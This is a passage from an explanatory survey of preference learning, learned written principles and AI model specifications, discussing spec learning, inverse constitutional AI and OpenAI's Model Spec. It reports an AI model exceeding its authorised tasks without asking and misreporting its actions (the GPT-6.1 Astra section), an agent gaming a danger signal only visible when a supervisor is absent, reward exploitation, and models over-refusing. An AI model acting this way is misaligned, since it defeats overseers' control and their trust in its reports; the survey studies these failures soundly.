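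In their summarising experiment, Munos and colleagues trained one version of the language model only to beat the original, according to their learned preference model. The independent judge preferred this version to the original 94% of the time, the lowest figure for any trained version, compared with 99% for the ordinary RLHF model. This version may have exploited errors in the preference model, but the untuned settings may also have lowered its score. A preference model is itself a learned network, so replacing a reward model with one doesn't remove the risk that training will exploit its errors.

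### Are preferences the right target?

Even a perfect record of people's preferences might be the wrong thing to optimise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects the idea that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies their preferences as far as possible, and with a group if it does the same for the group's combined preferences. The paper argues that people form preferences from values and reasons, and that the preferences alone don't show whether those reasons are good. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant.

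The comparison data illustrate the objection. One rater may choose the shorter of two answers because the longer one contains a false claim, and another may choose it because they are tired. The reward model receives the same label from both. Christiano and colleagues left a pair of clips out of the data when a rater said they could not compare them. That is reasonable for clips of a robot, but if the choice is between a kind answer and a frank one, the difficulty of comparing them may be the most important information the rater can give.

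*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction with the system that is learning them, so the system can score well by changing what they want. Suppose a news app gets a reward of 1 whenever a reader likes an article. It can find articles the reader already likes, or spend a month making the reader fond of articles that are cheap to produce. After that month, both strategies get the same reward.

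The strongest reply is that reward learning doesn't have to treat preferences as the final goal. Jeon and colleagues treat a person's choices only as evidence about the reward that person intends. Leike and colleagues say that their approach works with any ethical theory, given enough feedback. Developers can ask raters which answer better meets a standard instead of which one they like, as in the harmlessness comparisons. The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer would also have to be applied to particular cases, and comparing cases is one way to do that. A reward that depends on the whole history could penalise the news app for manipulating its readers.

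This reply answers much of the objection, but it requires raters to see what matters. A rater who sees only the final article can't tell how the reader came to like it, so the reward model has no evidence of manipulation to learn from. The reply also doesn't help with answers that people can't compare. A reward model has to score one answer higher or score both the same. If they tie, a small improvement to either should settle the choice, but someone torn between a kind answer and a frank one may still be torn after the frank one gets slightly better.

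## Learning written principles from preference judgments

A reward model stores what it learns from people's comparisons in neural network weights, which nobody can read. A machine can also turn comparisons into written principles and give these to a language model as instructions, which makes ordinary prose the specification language. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, claim that principles learned from about 20 comparisons can match fine-tuning on a thousand.

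### From twenty judgments to a prompt

The user supplies a brief instruction and a few comparisons, each with a request, a preferred response and a rejected one. For example, a user who wants secure code might include a comparison between two programs that look up a customer by name. The rejected program inserts whatever the customer typed directly into a database command, so an attacker could type commands of their own.

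The method has four steps:

1. A language model called the proposer reads the pairs and suggests rules that would explain the choices, such as "check everything a user types before using it".
2. A program groups rules with similar meanings and removes duplicates.
3. A language model tests the remaining rules on held-out pairs, and the program ranks them by how common and how accurate they are.
4. Another language model writes up the best rules as a specification of 150 to 300 words.

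The specification then goes in front of every query. The model that answers keeps its original weights.

Krishnan and colleagues wrote the same rules as a numbered list and as a paragraph describing the kind of assistant the model should be. With 20 random preference pairs, a model given the paragraph beat a fine-tuned model in 70% of comparisons, averaged over five datasets, while a model given the list beat it in only 47%. For psychotherapy responses, the figures were 60% and 11%. The wording can therefore matter as much as the rules, which makes the effect of an edit hard to predict.

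More pairs did not reliably help. The average over seven datasets was 64% with 10 pairs, 65% with 20 and 62% with 50. On a dataset about common misconceptions, the specification learned from 20 pairs won 93% of comparisons, while the one learned from 30 won 27%. The results don't support Krishnan and colleagues' conclusion that it makes little difference which pairs the method receives. When they chose the pairs whose preferred responses had the lowest quality scores, the five-dataset average fell from 70% to 46%.

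### Specifications against fine-tuning

In the main experiment, three versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, answered the same new requests. One version was unmodified, one had the specification, and one had been through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO used 1,000 pairs (900 for misconceptions) and the specification used 20. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged the responses three times in varying order, and the majority verdict counted. There were 100 requests per dataset, except for misconceptions, which had 44. The table shows how often the first version named in each column won:

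| Dataset | Specification v. DPO | Specification v. unmodified | DPO v. unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 83% | 66% | 71% |
| Code with and without bugs | 82% | 71% | 67% |
| Common misconceptions | 80% | 64% | 61% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 75% | 78% | 79% |
| Secure code | 73% | 73% | 68% |
| Psychotherapy responses | 71% | 84% | 81% |
| General helpfulness | 58% | 55% | 70% |
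| Average | 75% | 70% | 71% |

The specification beat DPO on every dataset, although its 58% win rate for general helpfulness could be due to chance. Against the unmodified model, the two methods did about equally well. On Stack Exchange, DPO beat the unmodified model more often than the specification did, yet lost to the specification 83% of the time. These win rates are consistent with each other, but they make the 75% weak evidence that a specification improves a model more than DPO does.

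The judge's verdicts also call for caution. For 13% to 25% of requests, depending on the dataset, its three verdicts formed a cycle, with each version beating one of the others. Random verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time, which matches the judge's rate on general helpfulness. On that dataset, with the same proposer and 20 pairs, the specification beat DPO 58% of the time according to GLM-5.1, but only 29% according to a Gemma model.

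Krishnan and colleagues compared GLM-5.1's judgments with known preferences and report that it was clearly above chance on all three datasets. But on the misconceptions dataset, it got 12 of 20 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well a quarter of the time. On the psychotherapy dataset, it gave no usable verdict for about 70% of response pairs.

They acknowledge that no people judged the results and that they tested only one base model and one DPO set-up. They also picked the best proposer for each dataset after seeing the scores, though the three proposers' averages differed by only two points. They recommend the method for narrow domains whose preferences fit into a few principles. On general helpfulness, which covers requests of every kind, the specification barely improved on the unmodified model, and DPO won 70% of the time. Their explanation is plausible but rests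 largely on one dataset, the one on which the judge was least consistent.

### Reconstructing people's choices

Krishnan and colleagues adapted their method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which was meant to explain preference data. In constitutional AI, people write principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses them to judge responses. Inverse constitutional AI (ICAI) starts from the judgments and looks for the principles.

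A language model proposes rules for each pair, and a program merges similar ones. The model then applies each rule to every pair and votes for one response or marks the rule as irrelevant. By default, the method drops rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few, usually five.

To score the constitution, a language model reads it and labels the pairs again. The score is the percentage of labels that match the originals. If 43 of 65 match, the score is 66%, while guessing would give about 50%.

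A model may match preference labels well without much help from the constitution. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o matched 73% of labels with no constitution and 68% with one, because it already shared most of the preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label. GPT-4o then matched 27% without a constitution and 66% with one, so the constitution clearly changed its choices. But reversing GPT-4o's usual choices matched 72%, so the constitution may have done little more than make it pick the worse response.

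A good score also doesn't show why people made their choices. The best constitution for the ordinary AlpacaEval labels began with a rule to select the response "that includes redundant information". People may have liked detailed answers, which are often repetitive, and probably didn't want the redundancy itself. In a separate test with a smaller model, a similar rule matched only 45% of the choices it applied to, although it applied to fewer than 50 pairs. So a constitution can apparently score well even if some of its rules are poor.

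Very different constitutions can also score equally well, just as several reward functions can fit the same comparisons. Findeis and colleagues warn that people could exploit this to make discriminatory claims about groups. In one of their case studies, a constitution favouring concise answers matched 77% of the choices of people born in one region. However, there were only 30 choices, which the researchers had also used to write the constitution, and they had included only cases in which these people preferred one particular model.

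*Democratic ICAI* (2026) argues that explaining each choice in a single pass misses much of the nuance. Its method has several personas debate the reasons for each choice before it extracts principles.

### Combining the principles

Suppose a constitution has three principles, which favour accurate, short and friendly responses. One response is more accurate, and the other is shorter and friendlier. The constitution doesn't specify whether to take a majority vote of the principles, which favours the second response, or to give accuracy priority, which favours the first.

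Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of using the same principles to choose between responses. One gives a language model the whole constitution, and the other takes a majority vote of the individual principles. Across three preference datasets and six language models, the two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time. The language model given the whole constitution matched people's choices slightly more often, at 64.5% against 60.7% for the majority vote. However, it can fill gaps in the principles with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy may not come from the constitution.

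How a constitution combines its principles also affects what it can express. Three principles can each rank the responses consistently and still produce a cycle when each pair of responses is decided by a majority of the principles, as with the three groups of raters in the previous section. A constitution that uses majority rule can therefore express preferences that a single score per response cannot. Applying the principles in strict order of priority produces no cycle, because lower principles only break ties.

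Different models can interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they chose the same response about 73% of the time. A model asked twice gave the same answer about 81% of the time, so random variation explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had succeeded or failed. Agreement between models barely changed, but agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73% to 78%, and their accuracies became almost equal, at 65.5% and 64.6% respectively. A developer could therefore replace the language model's final judgment with a simple vote with little loss of accuracy, but would still need a model to work out what each principle favours.

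### Rules from danger warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested whether a language model can write safety rules when its only safety feedback is whether an action was dangerous. The model sees an ordinary reward, but a hidden score measures what the designer really wants. After each step, a program with access to the hidden score sends the model one bit, which is 1 if the action was dangerous and 0 otherwise. A preference comparison at least shows a better response, but this bit doesn't indicate why the action was dangerous or what to do instead.

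The model starts with the instruction "Navigate to the target efficiently." It plans a complete run, and the environment returns the reward and any warnings. After three runs, the model looks for actions that came before warnings, compares them with the actions in runs without warnings, and writes a new specification of at most ten rules. It carries only this specification into the next round. Gallego ran three rounds in each of five small grid worlds.

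In one grid, a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing it straight down is the fastest route and earns a reward of 45, but this traps the box in a corner, which the designer doesn't want, so the hidden score is 35. A detour that pushes the box sideways gets 43 for both the reward and the hidden score. After one round, the model had written that for the box's square, "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". By the final round, it usually took the detour, while versions that received no warnings usually trapped the box.

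With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five grids. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both learned to avoid warnings in five text scenarios, such as moving a database.

However, zero warnings doesn't always mean safe behaviour. In another grid, stepping on a certain tile always subtracts 30 points from the hidden score, but it subtracts them from the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. The safe route scores 41, while Claude's median hidden score was 25, even though its median number of warnings was zero. The program warned only when the hidden score fell below the visible reward, so it gave no warning if Claude stepped on the tile while the supervisor was present.

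Gallego also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes a model less safe by encouraging it to exploit the reward. The clearest decline was in a boat race, where Claude's median hidden score was −10, compared with 20 for a version that didn't reflect. But its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it wasn't exploiting the reward successfully. The comparison was also unfair, because the reward-only version had less information and was falsely reassured by the message "No safety warnings", which it received even after dangerous actions.

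When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average, though the drop ranged from nothing to 59% across the grids. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which are probably worse, since the model can't write a rule about a hazard it is never warned about. The model also started with a lot of knowledge about such puzzles, so the results don't show that one bit per step would be enough in an unfamiliar environment.

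### When a sentence is worth more than a score

People could also explain what was wrong. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much this can help. One of their examples is a mathematical solution with a fixed number of steps, but a combination lock works the same way. Suppose a lock has four dials with ten digits each. The number of attempts needed to open it depends on what the learner hears after each wrong one:

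| Feedback | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|
| The combination is wrong | 10,000 |
| Which dial is the first wrong one | 37 |
| The correct digit for the first wrong dial | 5 |
| The whole combination | 2 |

For a combination lock with L dials and k digits per dial, the difficulty of learning the combination grows like kᴸ if the feedback is only right or wrong, like k × L if it locates the first mistake, and like L if it gives the correction. An explanation can therefore be exponentially more useful than a score. Gallego's step-by-step warnings have a similar advantage because they show where in a run something went wrong.

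For other problems, Xu and colleagues define a measure called the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward could still be surprising, given the feedback on all earlier attempts. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite, because no amount of such feedback narrows down the reward.

The results depend on three main assumptions. First, the true explanation of the task is among those the learner considers, and the learner can use any explanation to work out how good each action would be. Second, the learner can check whether a piece of feedback fits an explanation. Third, on average, the feedback fits the true explanation at least as well as any other.

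Under these assumptions, the HELiX algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best possible reward on average, even without observing the reward. Its total shortfall from the best possible reward over T attempts grows at most about as fast as T^(3/4). Progress can be slow, since halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many attempts. HELiX did better than standard prompting in the games Battleship and Minesweeper.

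The second and third assumptions are hard to meet when people give the feedback and a language model interprets it. The theory allows for random mistakes, and a model that disagrees with itself on 19% of votes may still be good enough. Consistent mistakes are worse. If a rater always says "too long" when the real problem is a false claim, the wrong explanation fits the feedback best, and more feedback makes the learner more confident in that explanation.

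The spec learning and ICAI experiments didn't use such explanations. In the secure-code example, the preferred program might also be longer, so the proposer could infer a rule favouring long programs. A rater who wrote "this one doesn't check what the customer typed" would rule out the length explanation with a single comparison.

### Prose or a reward model?

Findeis and colleagues compared constitutions with a reward model called PairRM, which they fine-tuned on the same pairs. The table shows how often each matched people's choices on new AlpacaEval pairs:

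| Labels | Training pairs | GPT-4o with a constitution | Fine-tuned PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 68% | 69% |
| Reversed | 65 | 66% | 38% |
| Reversed | 324 | 61% | 50% |

The constitution and PairRM fit ordinary preferences about equally well. The constitution did much better on reversed labels, where PairRM had to unlearn its earlier training from a few examples. Another table in the paper gives PairRM 47% instead of 38%. But GPT-4o is a large general model, while PairRM has only 400 million parameters, so the gap doesn't come from the specification language alone. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model trained on much more data could fit better than a constitution. The general-helpfulness results are consistent with this, although DPO has no separate reward model.

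Written principles are much easier to read and edit than a reward model. A developer who finds a rule that favours redundant answers can delete it, whereas removing the same bias from a reward model usually means changing the data and retraining. However, Krishnan and colleagues warn that developers may treat a written rule as a guarantee even when the model doesn't follow it reliably, and that users can override written instructions more easily than trained behaviour.

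A written constitution is easy to give to another model, but the results may change. GPT-4o matched 70% of the reversed labels with one of its own constitutions. With the same text, Claude 3 Opus matched 59% and Claude 3 Haiku 60%, up from 24% and 37% without it. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched only 39% with constitutions that GPT-4o had written. A reward model can also score responses from other models, and its results are easier to reproduce because it gives the same response the same score every time. But to change how another model behaves, developers normally have to train that model against the scores or generate several responses and pick the best.

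Prose can also express goals that no score for single responses can, such as "when asked to flip a coin, say heads half the time". But comparisons of single responses don't reveal that rule, so someone would have to write it down.

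## How well published model specifications settle behaviour

Model specifications are prose documents in which AI developers state how their language models should behave. People can state almost any goal in prose, from "never touch water" to "say heads half the time", but prose has no exact rules for working out what a sentence requires in a particular case. A specification can therefore cover a situation and still leave the right behaviour undecided.

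### What the documents contain

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should talk with teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

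| Level | Who can change or override it |
|---|---|
| Root | only OpenAI, by revising the document |
| System | OpenAI, through a message to the model |
| Developer | companies that build products on the model |
| User | users and those companies, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | users and those companies, even by implication |

A higher level overrides a lower one. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but no request overrides a root rule. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

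This is a strict priority, like that of the agent that put safety first and rarely cleaned. OpenAI largely avoids that problem because most root rules prohibit particular kinds of behaviour, so they don't conflict with requests outside those prohibitions. But someone still has to decide what each prohibition covers.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) quote Anthropic's explanation that during training the model drew one principle at a time, both to revise its answers and to judge which of two answers was better. Buyl and colleagues point out that this leaves open how to rank the principles when they conflict.

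### Turning the text into training data

In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train a model on a long specification without human-written examples. They took rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and made ten smaller specifications of 8 to 13 rules each.

For each specification, one language model plans how to provoke a violation, and another writes a request that follows the plan. A third answers, and a judge model checks the answer against the rules. If the answer breaks a rule within five turns, it becomes the rejected response in a training pair. The model to be trained is then given the rules and answers the same request, and its answer becomes the preferred response. One starting point was a teacher's request for a story about a magical forest, with the rule that the answer should be unobjectionable if shared with children.

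Wang and colleagues trained three open models on these pairs, using direct preference optimisation mixed with ordinary instruction examples. Each specification had between 277 and 720 pairs. The table shows the average compliance score across the ten specifications, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
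| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Every model improved on every specification. The paper describes gains of 1.8% to 26.9% as absolute, but its table shows that these are relative gains and that the largest was 32.3%. In absolute terms, the scores rose by about 0.02 to 0.23. The models didn't improve simply by refusing more. On one test of harmless requests, GPT-oss-20B's refusal rate fell from 51% to between 27% and 36%. Each training pair cost about four cents to make.

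However, Wang and colleagues had to write their own order of priority for conflicting rules. Rules about the assistant's basic mission come first, then rules about handling requests, then rules about content. Prohibitions take priority over encouragements only within the same category. Taken literally, this order would let a general encouragement about the mission override an absolute prohibition on content, which is not how OpenAI's levels of authority work. The scores therefore partly measure compliance with the researchers' reading of the rules.

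### Forcing a choice between two values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for requests that a specification doesn't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Three language models wrote requests that force a trade-off between the two values in a pair, along with variants in which the user clearly favours one of them. This produced over 410,000 requests, of which the researchers kept about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

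In one request, for the pair "task adherence" and "business optimization", a user about to address a company board asks for a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used the scale to score the actual answers. Their measure of disagreement is:

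D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value's scores

Suppose five models answer the cloud request and score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 for task adherence, but 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 for business optimisation. The standard deviations are about 2.3 and 0.5, so D is 2.3. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so high disagreement means that at least two answers have scores at least three points apart.

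### Checking the answers against the text

The researchers tested five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification then public. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document with each request and answer, and called the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The majority decided, and "ambiguous" counted against the answer. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind:

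| Verdict on the five answers | Random requests | High disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the specification itself may have a problem. If five models give very different answers and none complies, perhaps no answer could. All five models failed to comply about five times as often on requests with high disagreement as on random requests. When the researchers grouped requests by the amount of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest.

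Even in the highest group, though, at least one answer passed for about nine requests in ten. The middle row of the table is also evidence against contradiction as the usual explanation. If the judges were right, every request in that row had a compliant answer, and some of the models didn't give one.

The judges themselves often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, o3 to 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5%. Two judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time on average. Judges who objected to 40% of answers at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time, so their agreement beyond chance was:

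(72 − 52) / (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42

This measure, called Fleiss' kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five answers would have failed for 49.4% instead of 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. According to o3, the response complied with the specification because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the specification rather than to mistakes.

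Judges can also pass very different answers under the same specification. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed all of these answers, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more useful ones.

These models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how well current models comply. The disagreements over what the text means are more likely to last, unless OpenAI has rewritten the relevant passages.

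### Three explanations of a violation

A model's answer may fail because the specification contradicts itself, because it is too vague to decide the case, or because the model didn't follow a clear specification. A developer who can't tell these causes apart may rewrite a rule when the model needed better training, or retrain a model on a rule that nobody can apply consistently.

Zhang and colleagues found that "assume best intentions" often conflicts with the rules on safety. For example, a user who claims to design banknotes might ask how counterfeiters copy holograms. Refusing may treat an honest designer as a criminal, but answering could help a counterfeiter. Zhang and colleagues call these conflicts fundamental contradictions because either response violates part of the specification. They also trace them to a gap in the section on prohibited content, which doesn't list the risks in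 question.

The October 2025 text settles what the model should do once the reader has classified the request. If a prohibition covers copying holograms, the model should refuse. If none does, it should help, because OpenAI tells it to refuse only when the rules require it. If two root rules really conflict, it should default to inaction. But the text doesn't specify which of these cases the request falls under, so the apparent contradiction is largely a problem of vagueness. A program can check a logical formula for contradictions, but someone would first have to translate the prose into logic, and to do that they would have to decide what the prohibition covers.

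Other failures are harder to classify. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing, against the scientific evidence, that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the Model Spec, they were supposed to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples the assistant helps a user plan a tobacco company without moralising. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between this instruction and the emphasis on factual accuracy. But the models may also have learned a caution that the Model Spec doesn't require. The fact that all five refused doesn't show which explanation is right, since models from one company probably share much of their training.

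A clear ranking of principles may not be enough to settle behaviour either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to rank 16 values, then put each model's own ranking in its instructions before giving it a series of dilemmas. Adding the ranking didn't reliably make a model's choices match it better, and it made the Claude models' choices match less well. Training on a ranking might work better than a prompt. Mahajan and colleagues also found that many models, when allowed, answered "depends" or "equal preference" so often that their choices gave no stable ranking. Tests that force a choice can therefore make a model's priorities look firmer than they are.

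OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models depart from the text. Training may lag behind a revision, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, miss rare situations, or generalise in an unintended way. These reasons all concern the model, but OpenAI also says it revises the document when reasonable readings lead to different behaviour, so it accepts that the text can be at fault.

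### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

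The Model Spec is unusually clear here. The October 2025 version has a root rule that an assistant must keep strictly to the scope it has agreed with the user, and "no exceptions apply" even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. If the assistant can't finish the task within that scope, it must ask for approval. If OpenAI's tests set clear limits and later versions kept this rule, the model broke a clear rule.

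A contradiction in the text seems unlikely, because the Model Spec puts staying within scope ahead of pushing through obstacles. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the two, and the model had become less likely to stop short on difficult tasks. The conflict may instead lie in training. If training rewards a model more for finishing a task than for stopping to ask, the model can learn to carry on without permission. This would fit OpenAI's point about accidentally teaching the wrong behaviour, but the public reports don't confirm it.

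Vagueness is harder to rule out. A user can agree to a scope without spelling it out, for example by choosing a coding tool that applies changes automatically. If that user asks the agent to fix a memory leak, it may be unclear whether the agent is also allowed to install new software. The news reports don't describe the test tasks, the limits that OpenAI set, or how often the model exceeded them. But vague limits wouldn't explain why a model misreported its own actions.

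According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the decline. The reports show that OpenAI considered the behaviour a failure, but not why the model behaved that way.

### Leaving room for judgment

Vagueness also has advantages. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who asks whether the tooth fairy is real. A strict honesty rule would require "no", but OpenAI prefers an answer that doesn't spoil the belief, since the user may be a child or a parent with a child nearby. An author who added an exception for the tooth fairy would need another for Father Christmas. A general principle of considering the context covers both, provided the model understands the relevant concepts, as Kohli's listener had to understand what a car is.

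OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and so needs rulings and clarifications. It defends leaving some cases to judgment, but with detailed rules and examples for the rest rather than only a few broad principles. It argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

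Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom of annotators, human or machine, to decide which answer is better. In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. The principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. One answer mentions depression, diabetes and even a brain tumour, another refers the user to a doctor, and a third says the user is certainly healthy. The annotator's choice depends on which principle they put first, but the recorded preference doesn't show which one.

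Buyl and colleagues found that annotators of two publicly available safety datasets had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on human preferences could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but language models trained with human feedback did not necessarily do so. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed significantly from the annotators'.

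*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every choice an annotator makes is a small act of interpretation, because principles like "avoid harm" don't specify how to weigh them against each other in borderline cases. Courts also have discretion, but they develop precedents case by case and other courts can review their decisions, whereas an annotator usually just picks an answer. A trained model can then repeat that choice across millions of conversations.

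The objection is that discretion leaves part of the specification to the judge. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 read the same Model Spec and gave different verdicts on about a third of the answers. If a developer used one of them to choose training data, the resulting model would learn that judge's interpretation, and nobody could discover this from the published text alone.

This is a good argument for publishing the judge's decisions, but a weaker one for replacing principles with detailed rules, which also need interpreting. OpenAI's worked examples already act as a small body of case law. Another example would help where judges disagree, as they do on the request for a home-school curriculum. A developer could also settle whether the curriculum complies by making one judge's verdict final, but the answer would depend on whether the developer had chosen o3 or Claude 4 Sonnet.
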